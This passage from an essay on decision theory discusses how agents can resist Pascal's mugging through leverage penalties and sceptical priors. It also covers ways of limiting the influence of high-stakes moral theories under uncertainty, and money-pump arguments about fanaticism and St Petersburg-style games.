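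In 2007, de Blanc proved that unbounded utility is incompatible with a certain kind of prior, meaning the probabilities an agent starts from. An agent can therefore keep her unbounded utility function if she has a good reason to drop the floor on those probabilities. The LessWrong encyclopedia entry *Pascal's Mugging* warns that people sometimes misread the result as proof that unbounded utility is itself inconsistent.

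### Few people can control the fates of many

In a 2007 comment on *Pascal's Mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for belief to fall as the promised stakes rise. He proposed that what happens to a great many people is unlikely to depend on what any random person claims she can do. Other readers had proposed giving a low probability to any situation in which a great many people suffer, but that would be a poor way to reason about disasters. The first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and could not dismiss the possibility just because too many people would die.

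Suppose one person in a world of N + 1 people controls whether the other N live. Before looking at any evidence about who she is, an agent should give herself at most a 1/(N + 1) chance of being that person. The expected number of lives she controls is then at most N/(N + 1), which is slightly less than one.

Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. He allows for about ten people to share responsibility for each fate and about ten separate decisions to affect it, so his version caps the chance at 100/N.

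Yudkowsky also thinks a penalty of exactly 1/N is not enough. Every offer is then worth one expected life, so an agent who thinks $5 is too much to pay for a life can instead offer the mugger a penny to save a five-hundredth as many people, which she considers 500 times as likely. Expected value is also infinite, as in the St Petersburg game, because each of infinitely many possible stakes adds one expected life. He therefore combines the leverage penalty with a penalty for complexity. A hypothesis with a program of L bits and N lives at stake gets a probability of about 2⁻ᴸ/N, so it adds only about 2⁻ᴸ expected lives, and these amounts have a finite sum.

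De Blanc's theorem does not apply to this prior because the prior has no computable lower bound. Computing one would require an upper limit on the number of people in each program's world, and no general procedure can provide that.

### Rough estimates and ordinary experience

In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reached a similar conclusion without any assumption about control. He starts with two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handles this by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. The same adjustment would give the first restaurant about 3.97 and the second about 4.70.

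The essay treats claims about good deeds in the same way. Suppose experience tells the agent that the value of her actions follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that an action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is s. Bayes's rule, which describes how to combine prior beliefs with new evidence, gives an adjusted value of

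X / (s² + 1)

When the mugger promises a value of X, GiveWell assumes the error in that estimate is as large as X itself, since the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1), so a claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Once the claim exceeds 1, the mugger weakens his case by naming a larger number.

This result depends on the error growing with the claim. If s stays at 10 as X grows, a claim of a million is still worth about 9,900 after adjustment, and the adjusted value rises without limit. It stays bounded only if s² grows at least in proportion to X, which is the 1/N condition in another form.

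The normal distribution is also a strong assumption. It makes a value of 100 about 10²¹⁷¹ times less likely than a value near 0, whereas a 1/N penalty would make it only about 100 times less likely. Experience with ordinary choices cannot show that extreme values are that rare. GiveWell's essay acknowledges that priors are hard to justify, and notes that BeerAdvocate's rankings changed dramatically when the site changed its prior. The leverage penalty is better justified because it comes from counting how many people could be in control.

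### No broken axioms, but a great deal of evidence

An agent who adopts either prior can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because the axioms restrict how she ranks prospects once she has probabilities for the outcomes, not which probabilities she gives to a stranger's claims. She also respects stochastic dominance and can count every life equally.

She is still a fanatic in the technical sense. Her defence is that she hardly ever has reason to believe in a large enough prize. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger, given Beckstead and Thomas's results. It concedes that an agent with such a prior may still take some long shots.

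Lowering her belief in this way makes her very hard to convince. Under Bayes's rule, her odds after seeing evidence equal her prior odds multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If she starts at odds of 1 to 10¹⁰⁰, then to reach even odds she needs evidence that is about 10¹⁰⁰ times likelier if the claim is true.

Yudkowsky imagines that the mugger responds to a refusal by tearing open the sky. If the agent thought the chance of seeing this was one in a billion if no such claim were true, her credence in the mugger's claim rises from about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to about 10⁻⁹¹. A more spectacular display would not raise it much further, since a trick or a hallucination could produce that too.

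In another of his scenarios, a physicist finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. They also imply that our descendants could create a googolplex people, which would give everyone now alive far too much influence. Her colleague therefore has to reject the equations, although he would have accepted them on the same evidence if they had predicted fewer future people.

Yudkowsky replies that ordinary experience can supply more evidence than one might expect. Anyone who tosses a coin 332 times and writes down the results ends up believing in a sequence with a prior probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He estimates that the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived might influence 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life, and gives this a prior probability of around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence that one lives on Earth, and a person's eyes take in about a million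 bits a second. Looking around the room is therefore enough, provided hardly anyone elsewhere has similar experiences. But no human lifetime could supply enough evidence to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex.

The agent can also act on a claim without believing it. After the sky opens, her credence is about 10⁹/N, which makes paying the mugger worth about a billion expected lives, whatever N is. She hands over five dollars while almost certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning suspicious, and it is more troubling when she must give up more than five dollars. With a prior of 1/N, evidence that is only 2,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false makes acting on the claim worth 2,000 expected lives. She would then let 1,000 people die in order to act on it, even though, if N is 10¹⁰⁰, she gives it a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹⁷.

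If the sky really opened, Yudkowsky would rather conclude that his original probability had been wrong. The mugger objects that if Yudkowsky would change his mind after seeing the evidence, he should take the claim more seriously now. Yudkowsky admits his position is logically incoherent but thinks this is acceptable for someone who cannot work out everything his beliefs imply.

### What if the penalty is wrong?

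The agent also needs to be extremely sure of the penalty. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is a mistake and that the mugger's claim has a probability of one in a trillion however large N is. Otherwise the claim has a probability of 1/N. Her overall expectation, in lives, is

N × (0.999999 × 1/N + 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 1 + 10⁻¹⁸ × N

Paying the mugger therefore has a higher expected value than saving 1,000 people for certain once N exceeds about 10²¹. A constant discount factor of one in a million gives the same threshold, because a fixed doubt about the penalty has the same effect as a constant discount.

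The mixture also makes de Blanc's theorem apply again. If she gives a one-in-a-million credence to a prior with a computable floor, the mixture's probabilities can't fall below a millionth of that floor, which is still positive and computable, so her expected utilities diverge.

In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger raises a version of this objection by asking whether an error-prone human could make 3↑↑↑3 statements and be wrong only about once. Yudkowsky agrees that nobody could, but replies that general fallibility cannot justify raising the probability of every strange claim, since the probabilities would then add up to more than 1. This is a good objection to a minimum credence for every claim, but not to the mixture, because a weighted average of two sets of probabilities that each add up to 1 also adds up to 1.

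A stronger reply is that her doubt about the penalty should shrink as N grows. The penalty follows from counting, because at most a tiny fraction of people in any finite world can each have sole control over nearly everyone else. If that is right, any alternative that gives her a one-in-a-trillion chance of controlling 10¹⁰⁰ people is mistaken about her place in the world.

But the counting argument rests on assumptions, and there is no obvious reason why doubt about them should shrink as N grows. One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* replaces the people with pigs on a vast factory farm. The agent knows that she is not a pig, so she may have no reason to treat herself as a random member of the group, yet the pigs' suffering still counts. The penalty works only if the beings who matter morally are also those she might have turned out to be. Another commenter argues that Solomonoff induction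 would have to change to accept the Doomsday Argument, which infers from how early we were born that humanity probably has few people still to come. Many philosophers reject that argument. An agent who gives them even a one-in-a-million chance of being right needs some further reason to ignore the mugger.

### A belief is not a discount

The penalty is a claim about what is likely to be true, so it should affect every choice the agent bases on it. Suppose she would rather bet $10 on the dark energy equations than on a die landing on six. If she switches to the die when the prize is 10¹⁰⁰ lives, she is using the penalty to discount the stakes. This violates Savage's postulate that the prize should not affect which of two events she prefers to bet on. An agent who really believed in the penalty would choose the die in both cases.

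GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* proposes something closer to a discount. It holds that an expected-value estimate based on weaker evidence should get less weight, even when the estimate already includes a Bayesian adjustment. That adjustment has already lowered the estimate to account for the weak evidence, so any further reduction needs a justification other than how likely the claim is to be true.

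## The view that each of several values should have a limited say

An agent can accept the probabilities and the stakes and still object to letting one value decide every choice. Most people care about several things, and many are unsure which moral theory is right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a woman who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, over a billion for each human being. That number is large enough to outweigh her low credence that they can suffer, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to them, though she is almost sure that this achieves nothing.

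An expected-utility maximiser who is unsure which moral theory is right can maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is a number for how good an option is according to a theory. She multiplies each theory's number by her credence in that theory and adds up the results, just as she would if she were unsure about the weather. People who dislike letting one high-stakes value or theory decide every choice want each to have a limited say, which depends on how important or credible it is and does not grow with its stakes.

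### Why the weights cannot depend on the stakes

Harsanyi's theorem, which came up earlier as an argument about the welfare of different people, also applies to one agent with several values. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) uses it in this way. The theorem has three premises:

- Each value ranks prospects by the expectation of some utility function.
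- The agent's overall ranking does so too, with the same probabilities.
- Pareto indifference: if two prospects are equally good by every value, the agent finds them equally good.

It follows that the agent's overall utility is a weighted sum of the utilities u₁ to uₙ that her values assign:

U = c + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The constant c and the weights are fixed numbers. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds the strong Pareto premise that the agent prefers a prospect that is better by one value and no worse by any other, which excludes weights of zero. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, but later writers have proved the theorem in several other ways.

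An expected-utility maximiser that satisfies Pareto indifference must give each future life the same weight, however many are at stake. Suppose the agent values present lives and future lives, each in proportion to the number saved, and saving nobody has an overall utility of 0. It can either save a billion future people for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10¹⁵. Both options save a billion future people in expectation, and neither affects anyone alive now, so by Pareto indifference the agent must find them equally good. Saving 10¹⁵ future people must therefore have a million times the overall utility of saving a billion. The same reasoning works for any two numbers of future people.

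Suppose the weight she gives future lives shrinks as the stakes grow, so that she counts 10¹⁵ future lives as only ten times as good as a billion. She then thinks the certain billion is 100,000 times as good as the gamble, although neither of her values gives her a reason to prefer the certainty. She could say that her concern for future lives itself levels off, but that caps that value's utility, and the theorem still requires her to give the capped value a fixed weight.

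Suppose one coin toss saves both a present group and a future group on heads and nobody on tails, while another saves the present group on heads and the future group on tails. The two tosses have the same expected utility according to each value, so the agent must be indifferent between them. The utility of saving both groups must therefore equal the sum of the utilities of saving each.

Violating the Pareto premise slightly would not help an expected-utility maximiser much. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if she nearly satisfies the premise, her utility function is nearly a weighted sum. An agent who wants a weight to shrink drastically has to violate the premise badly or give up an axiom of expected utility.

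### Equal stakes in every pair

The most direct way to limit a value's say is to rescale every value to the same stakes whenever the agent compares two options. Suppose she can spend a budget in three ways, x, y and z, and her three values assign them these utilities:

| Value | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Animals | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Future people | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 0 | 10¹⁵ |

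If she added up the numbers as they stand, the value concerning future people would decide every choice, and she would choose z. Instead, she compares the options in pairs and rescales each value so that the gap between the two options is 1. Between x and y, the values concerning people alive today and future people each favour x by 1, and the value concerning animals favours y by 1, so x wins by 1. By the same method, y beats z and z beats x.

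Her preferences form a cycle, so a trader could exploit her as the dean exploited the academic. Changing the size of the stakes makes no difference, because after rescaling only how the options rank on each value matters.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give an example with the same structure, in which the agent has one-third credence in each of three theories. They compare it to Condorcet's voting paradox, in which three voters with these rankings produce majorities for x over y, y over z, and z over x.

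She can avoid the cycle by rescaling only once, over all three options. Setting the worst option for each value at 0 and the best at 1 gives:

| Value | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Animals | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Future people | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

She now chooses x, and since each option has a single total, no cycle can arise. But she has given future people a fixed weight of 10⁻¹⁵. This is a constant discount factor again, so an option that saves enough future people still outweighs her other values. For example, an option w that saves 10¹⁸ future people and does nothing else has a total of 1,000. Even a 1% chance of w is worth 10, which is far more than x.

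Suppose she rescales again to include w. The best option for future people is now w, so the gaps between x, y and z on that value almost vanish. The totals become about 1.0 for x, 1.5 for y, 0.5 for z and 1 for w. She turns down w, but adding it to the scale makes her switch from x to y.

### Using the large value only to break ties

The agent can also leave the large value unscaled and adopt one of the strict priority rankings that Hausner studied, with future lives ranked below present ones. This is called lexical demotion, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

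A ranking that puts saving present people first, and considers future people only to break ties, satisfies every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except Continuity. Completeness and Transitivity hold because the ranking compares prospects one value at a time, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. Independence holds because mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, shrinks the differences between them by the same factor and so leaves their order unchanged. Continuity fails because even the smallest chance of saving one present person ranks above the certain rescue of any number of future people.

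Lexical demotion also satisfies Pareto indifference. Harsanyi's conclusion does not apply to it because no single utility function represents the overall ranking. In effect, future lives have a weight greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.

The drawback, as before, is that exact ties are rare, so future lives hardly ever count. She could give them more influence by treating any difference of less than one expected present life as a tie. Suppose she starts with a plan that saves 1,000 present people, and someone offers her a series of swaps, each of which gives up half an expected present life and saves another trillion future people. She accepts 2,000 swaps and ends with a plan that saves nobody alive today. But when she compares that plan directly with the original, she prefers the original, so her preferences form a cycle.

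### Equal variance

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that an agent should give every moral theory the same range, by treating the best available options as equally good on all theories and the worst as equally bad. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue in *Moral Uncertainty* that this can give an improbable theory far too much say. In their example, Sophie has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and all wrong acts are about equally bad. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism that limits how good or bad outcomes can be, and on which the worst outcome is forcing ten billion people to live in agony. She can save her family by lying to a murderer at her door.

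If both theories have the same range over all possible acts, a lie is at least as bad on the first theory as ten billion lives of agony on the second. Even at Sophie's 1% credence in the first theory, the lie counts for as much as 100 million such lives, so she must not lie. If her credence were one in 100 million, the lie would still count for as much as 100 lives of agony.

MacAskill and colleagues instead propose equalising the variance of each theory's ratings, which is their average squared distance from their mean. To do this, the agent divides each theory's ratings by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. A theory that rates half of all acts at the top of its scale and half at the bottom has a large standard deviation relative to its range, so dividing by it reduces the theory's influence.

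How much this helps Sophie depends on how rare extreme acts are. Suppose only one possible act in a trillion is at either utilitarian limit and the others hardly differ. The standard deviation on the utilitarian theory is then about 10,000 lives. A lie makes a difference of two standard deviations on the absolutist theory, so it counts for about 20,000 lives, or 200 when weighted by her 1% credence. That is far below 100 million, but probably still more than the number of people in her family.

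In the argument for variance, a theory that rates all options equally has no say, because it never affects a choice. We can then measure any other theory's say by how far its ratings are from equal. With two options, we can treat a theory's ratings as the coordinates of a point, and the theories that rate both options equally form a diagonal line. A theory that rates the options −4 and 1 is about 3.5 units from the line, and one that rates them 3 and 4 is about 0.7 units away. For a given number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the ratings, so theories at equal distances have equal variances.

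The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objects that fairness applies to people, not theories. If a theory implies that little is at stake, we should represent it that way. MacAskill and colleagues accept this when two theories share a common scale, and they recommend equal variance only for theories whose stakes nobody can compare. An agent who counts present and future lives in the same units has a common scale, so their argument gives her no reason to rescale.

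Equal variance can also make a choice depend on options that nobody would take. In a case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grant administrator has four applications and is unsure whether animals matter morally.

| Application | If all sentient animals matter | If only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
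| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose he gives each theory a credence of one half. If he has only the first three applications and equalises variance, he funds eradicating the disease. Adding the migraine research raises the standard deviation in the first column from about 4 to about 28. The gaps between the other three applications in that column then count for much less, and he narrowly prefers the cash transfers.

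Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring variance only among options that no alternative matches or beats on every theory. This excludes the migraine research but not option w in the earlier example, which is best for future people. If the agent instead measures variance once over every option she might ever face, she returns to fixed weights, which a large enough offer can overwhelm.

### Parliaments and bargains

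Newberry and Ord limit each theory's say without rescaling its ratings, by developing a metaphor that Bostrom (2009) suggested informally. The agent imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates can negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises before voting. They believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a small group of delegates can change those odds, so the others have a reason to bargain with it. The agent actually takes the option with the most votes, so that an option with hardly any support never wins by luck.

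In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her parliament has 40 delegates who care only about human welfare, 30 who also care about vertebrates, 10 who care about all animals, and 20 who think eating pork is always wrong. Most delegates strongly oppose the pie, and the 10 who care about all animals strongly oppose the clams. Few delegates rank the curry first, but none strongly objects to it, so Newberry and Ord expect it to win.

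A theory cannot gain delegates by raising its stakes. But the parliament can violate Transitivity across separate choices, because the three rankings of x, y and z can produce the same cycle as before. Newberry and Ord call this "almost a necessary price" of avoiding fanaticism, citing an earlier version of Beckstead and Thomas's result that every theory is reckless, timid or non-transitive. They are right to say "almost", because an agent with a bounded utility function has transitive preferences and is timid instead.

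Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the vote with a bargaining rule from the mathematician John Nash. It requires a disagreement point, which represents what each theory would get if the theories could not agree. For each option, the agent takes each theory's gain over the disagreement point, raises it to the power of her credence in that theory, and multiplies the results. She chooses the option with the highest product:

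(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

Here d₁ is the disagreement point's utility on the first theory, and p₁ is the agent's credence in that theory. Multiplying all of a theory's utilities by a million raises every option's product by the same factor, so the agent's choice stays the same.

Suppose the woman who worries about insects thinks there is a 1% chance that they can suffer. Suppose also that each extra dollar given to a cause does as much good as the one before. If the disagreement point gives each theory its worst available result, she spends 1% of her budget on insects and the rest on other causes.

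This rule violates Independence. Suppose she is evenly split between two theories and must give her whole budget to one of two charities. On each theory, one charity is worth 1 and the other 0, but the theories disagree about which is which. Giving everything to either charity yields a product of 0. Tossing a coin between them gives each theory an expected gain of one half, and so yields a product of √½ × √½ = ½. She is therefore indifferent between the charities but prefers the toss to either of them, and once the coin lands, she prefers to toss it again. If she could split the money equally, she would be indifferent between doing so and tossing the coin, though most people who like to split their donations would not be happy to toss a coin instead.

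Bargaining also depends on which decisions the agent considers together. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also decide where to donate a budget. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory and common-sense morality. Each pair of numbers gives the utilitarian rating first and the common-sense rating second.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
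|---|---|---|
| Donate to reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Donate to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If she treats the decisions separately, the rule requires her to toss a fair coin for each. All four results are equally likely, so her expected rating is 0 on both theories. If she treats them as one decision, she lets two die and donates to reduce extinction risk, which is rated 9 on both. The moral parliament has a similar problem when it votes on one issue at a time. Bundling all of a person's decisions would solve it, but nobody could work out what such a parliament would decide.

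The choice of disagreement point can also bring back fanaticism, and nobody knows how to make that choice. Suppose a woman is 99% sure of one theory and gives a second theory 1%, and each theory favours a different one of two options by one unit. Suppose also that the disagreement point is 1,000 units worse than the second theory's option according to the first theory, and no worse than the first theory's option according to the second. Disagreement is then so bad according to the theory she is almost sure of that the rule selects the other theory's option. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to the best version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The published version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* leaves the question open.

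### Trimmed means and medians

A statistician who wants to stop a few extreme numbers from distorting an average can drop them or use the median. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, apply this idea to moral theories. They compare four rules:

- Expected choiceworthiness: average the theories' ratings, weighted by credence.
- Maximin: ignore the credences and choose the option whose lowest rating on any theory is highest.
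- Trimmed mean: for each option, drop the theories with the lowest ratings, as long as their total credence is at most k. Do the same at the top and average the rest.
- Median: use the rating with at most half of the credence below it and at most half above it.

Their example is a firefighting robot that has time to reach only one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, but there is only a 50% chance that they are home. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that rates going left at −1 and going right at −2. It has 1% credence in a theory of strict duties that rates going left at −10,000 and going right at −1,000, because it treats leaving a person in plain sight as much worse.

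| Rule | Left | Right | The robot goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | −100.99 | −11.98 | Right |
| Maximin | −10,000 | −1,000 | Right |
| Trimmed mean, k = 10% | −1 | −2 | Left |
| Median | −1 | −2 | Left |

Szabo and colleagues generalise from this case. They call a group of theories dominant if it would produce the agent's actual ranking on its own, while the remaining theories would produce a different one. A rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options the agent starts with, it is possible to add theories with a total credence of at most k that form a dominant group. A rule is Pascalian if it is k-fanatical for every k between 0 and one half.

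Expected choiceworthiness and maximin are both provably Pascalian. The proof for expected choiceworthiness adds a theory whose ratings contain a factor of 1 divided by the theory's own credence. Multiplying by the credence cancels this factor, so a theory with a credence of one in a trillion can have as much influence as one the agent is nearly sure of. A trimmed mean is not fanatical for theories with a total credence of k or less, but it is fanatical at any higher total credence. The median is not fanatical at any level below one half.

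The trimmed mean changes abruptly at its threshold. With k at 10%, the robot ignores the theory of strict duties if it has 10% credence in it, but at 11% it takes the theory into account and goes right. The median avoids this jump, but it disregards every other theory as soon as one has more than half the credence, however much is at stake on the others. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and lean towards trimming with a moderate k.

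Szabo and colleagues' result about the median is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose two theories have 49.5% credence each and a third has 1%. The first rates option A at 1,000,000 and option B at −10, the second rates them at −1 and 10, and the third rates them at 0 and 1. The median is 0 for A and 1 for B, so the agent chooses B. Without the third theory she would choose A, so the 1% theory is dominant by their definition. The median still counts as non-fanatical because they call a method fanatical only if someone could add a dominant group in every case, so a single case where this is impossible is enough to make a method non-fanatical.

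Both rules give each option a single number, so neither produces a cycle. But Harsanyi's theorem implies that they must break something else, and the median breaks Independence. Suppose an agent has equal credence in three theories and three programmes are available:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Programme B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
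| Programme C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

She prefers C to A and to B, but she prefers a coin toss between A and B to C. A trimmed mean with k just above one third gives the same results, because it drops the highest and lowest ratings and keeps the middle one.

Kosonen's money pump against small-probability discounting works here too. Suppose the agent holds a ticket for the coin toss, and a trader will offer to swap it for C once the coin has landed. She knows that she will accept, so keeping the ticket means ending up with C, which has a median of 1. For a fee that lowers every theory's rating by 0.2, she can stop the trader from making the offer. The toss minus the fee has a median of 1.3, so she pays. If she had kept the ticket without paying the fee and then refused the swap, the result would have been better by 0.2 on all three theories however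 the coin landed.

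## Whether letting the large value win is itself consistent

Kosonen's trader can exploit an agent who ignores small probabilities, and another who follows the median of several theories. He cannot exploit a fanatic who maximises expected value as long as every gamble has finitely many outcomes, because she satisfies Independence. This advantage, which seems a good reason not to discount at all, disappears if a gamble can have infinitely many outcomes. A trader can then exploit the fanatic too, and the principles that support fanaticism contradict weaker principles that almost everyone accepts.

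### A game better than every prize it offers

An agent who maximises expected lives saved prefers the St Petersburg game to every outcome it can produce. Any fanatic can face a game with the same feature, even if she never calculates an expected value, so the problem does not arise only from adding up infinitely many terms.

The construction starts with a first prize of 1,000 lives saved. Fanaticism implies that there is a second prize so large that a 1/4 chance of it, with nobody saved otherwise, is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. It also implies that there is a third prize so large that a 1/8 chance of it is better than the second prize for certain, and so on without end. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the agent wins the nth prize if that takes n tosses. The table gives prizes that would work for two different fanatics.

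| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize if she maximises expected lives | Prize if she maximises the expected square root of lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 50,000 | 2 million |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 5 | 1/32 | 50 million | 2 trillion |

The game offered to the agent who maximises expected lives has a 1/8 chance of saving 50,000 people and saves at least 1,000 in every other case. It therefore stochastically dominates a gamble with a 1/8 chance of saving 50,000 people and a 7/8 chance of saving nobody. She prefers that gamble to saving 5,000 people for certain, because we chose the third prize to make this true. By transitivity, she also prefers the game to saving 5,000 for certain. The same reasoning applies to every other prize, since each has a successor, so she prefers the game to every outcome it can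 produce.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, states fanaticism for any two outcomes where one is better than the other, without fixing a baseline such as saving nobody, so the construction can start from any such pair. It also works in reverse, so a fanatic about losses can face a game that she considers worse than any of its possible outcomes.

### The blue coin and the green coin

Tarsney uses games like this to build a money pump with two coins. In it, an agent who maximises expected lives saved faces three prospects, all with prizes from the sequence above. A blue coin determines the outcome of two of them, and a green coin determines the outcome of the third.

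| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better Blue saves | 50,000 | 1 million | 50 million |
| Worse Blue saves | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Green saves | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

She first chooses between the two blue prospects. If she takes Worse Blue, she has to keep it. If she takes Better Blue, she sees how the blue coin lands and may then exchange her outcome for Green, before she knows how the green coin lands.

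Suppose she takes Better Blue and the blue coin first lands heads on the second toss, which would save a million people. She prefers Green to every sure prize in the sequence, including this one, so she swaps. She would also swap after any other result. She knows this from the start, so she knows that taking Better Blue means ending up with Green. Worse Blue offers larger prizes than Green at the same odds, so she takes Worse Blue. But she could have taken Better Blue and refused the swap, which would have saved more people however the coin landed. If it lands heads on the first toss, Worse Blue saves 45,000 fewer people than Better Blue would have.

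The argument assumes that the agent respects stochastic dominance and transitivity, takes what she prefers at the last choice, and foresees that she will. It also assumes that rational preferences never lead an agent to a plan that is certain to be worse than another she could have followed.

The pump does not work with finitely many prizes. If the green coin's game ended after five tosses, Green would be worth 1,633,000 lives to her. She would swap a blue result of one million but keep a result of 50 million. The offer to swap could then only help her, so she would have no reason to avoid it.

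Even if the pump shows that fanatical preferences are irrational, it does not follow that an agent must ever prefer the sure thing, because she might have no preference either way. Completeness and stochastic dominance together show that she must sometimes prefer it. If she is not a fanatic, then for some sure good and some probability p, no prize is large enough to make her prefer the gamble at p and at every higher probability. By Completeness, for each prize she finds the sure good at least as good as the gamble at some probability of p or higher. By stochastic dominance, she strictly prefers the sure good to the gamble at any probability below p. Tarsney calls the requirement to have preferences like these "narrow anti-fanaticism".

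### Lin's ticket

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, trace the problem to the way the agent responds to information. They describe Lin, who values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game, which pays 2ⁿ dollars if a coin first lands heads on toss n. A stranger offers to swap it for his own ticket, which depends on a different coin, and to add $100. Lin pays $50 for a ride to his house. When she arrives, she learns that his coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, so his ticket is worth $16. Her own ticket is still unsettled and worth more to her than any finite sum, so she would have refused the swap whatever his result was, and she goes home $50 poorer.

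She would have done better to stay in, and planning ahead does not help her. In a variant, the stranger comes to her, tells her how her coin landed, and then offers to swap his unsettled ticket for hers if she pays him $100. She knows she will accept the offer no matter how her coin landed, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting, even though she could have met him and refused.

Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another given every possible answer to a question, and better given some answer, it is better overall. Savage's theory already implies this for questions with finitely many answers, and Russell and Isaacs extend it to questions with infinitely many. If Lin learned how her own coin landed, she would prefer the stranger's ticket, whatever the result. If she learned how his coin landed,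 she would prefer her own. The principle therefore requires her to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

Russell finds a similar conflict in Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley, which assumes that an option cannot be better overall if it is not better given any of the possible answers to a question. Worse Blue is better than Green by stochastic dominance, but it stops being better once the agent learns how the blue coin landed. Stochastic dominance and Wilkinson's principle therefore together imply that fanaticism is false, so his premises cannot all be true.

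A fanatic can also object that anyone who believes in incomparable options must reject Wilkinson's principle. Suppose that a hike and a show are incomparable, and that adding a sticker to the hike doesn't make it better than the show. One coin toss gives the hike and a sticker on heads and the show on tails. Another gives the show on heads and the plain hike on tails. The first toss is better overall, since it offers the same chances plus a sticker, but it is not better given heads or given tails. The principle doesn't allow this. Russell replies with a version that allows incomparability: if one option is at least as good as another given every answer, it is at least as good overall. Together with stochastic dominance, this version also rules out fanaticism.

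An agent with a bounded utility function satisfies all of these principles. Every game has a finite expected utility for her, and that utility is always the average of her expected utilities given each possible answer to a question. It may be hard to accept that she sometimes refuses nearly certain improvements, but no one can use a blue or green coin to exploit her.

### Improving every prize

The same problem arises without any sequence of choices. In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Christiano (2022) assumes an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last, so an even chance of the next prize or nothing is always better than the present prize for certain. Christiano also assumes that replacing every prize in a game with something better makes the game better, even when there are infinitely many prizes.

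Suppose a gamble has a 1/2 chance of saving 1,000 lives, a 1/4 chance of saving 3,000, a 1/8 chance of saving 9,000, and so on. We replace each prize with an even chance of the next prize or of saving nobody. The 1/2 chance of saving 1,000 becomes a 1/4 chance of saving 3,000 and a 1/4 chance of saving nobody. The 1/4 chance of saving 3,000 becomes a 1/8 chance of saving 9,000 and a 1/8 chance of saving nobody, and so on.

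| People saved | 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the replacements | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Probability after the replacements | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Every replacement was an improvement, so the new game should be better. But its only difference from the old one is that a 1/2 chance of saving 1,000 people has become a 1/2 chance of saving nobody, which makes it worse.

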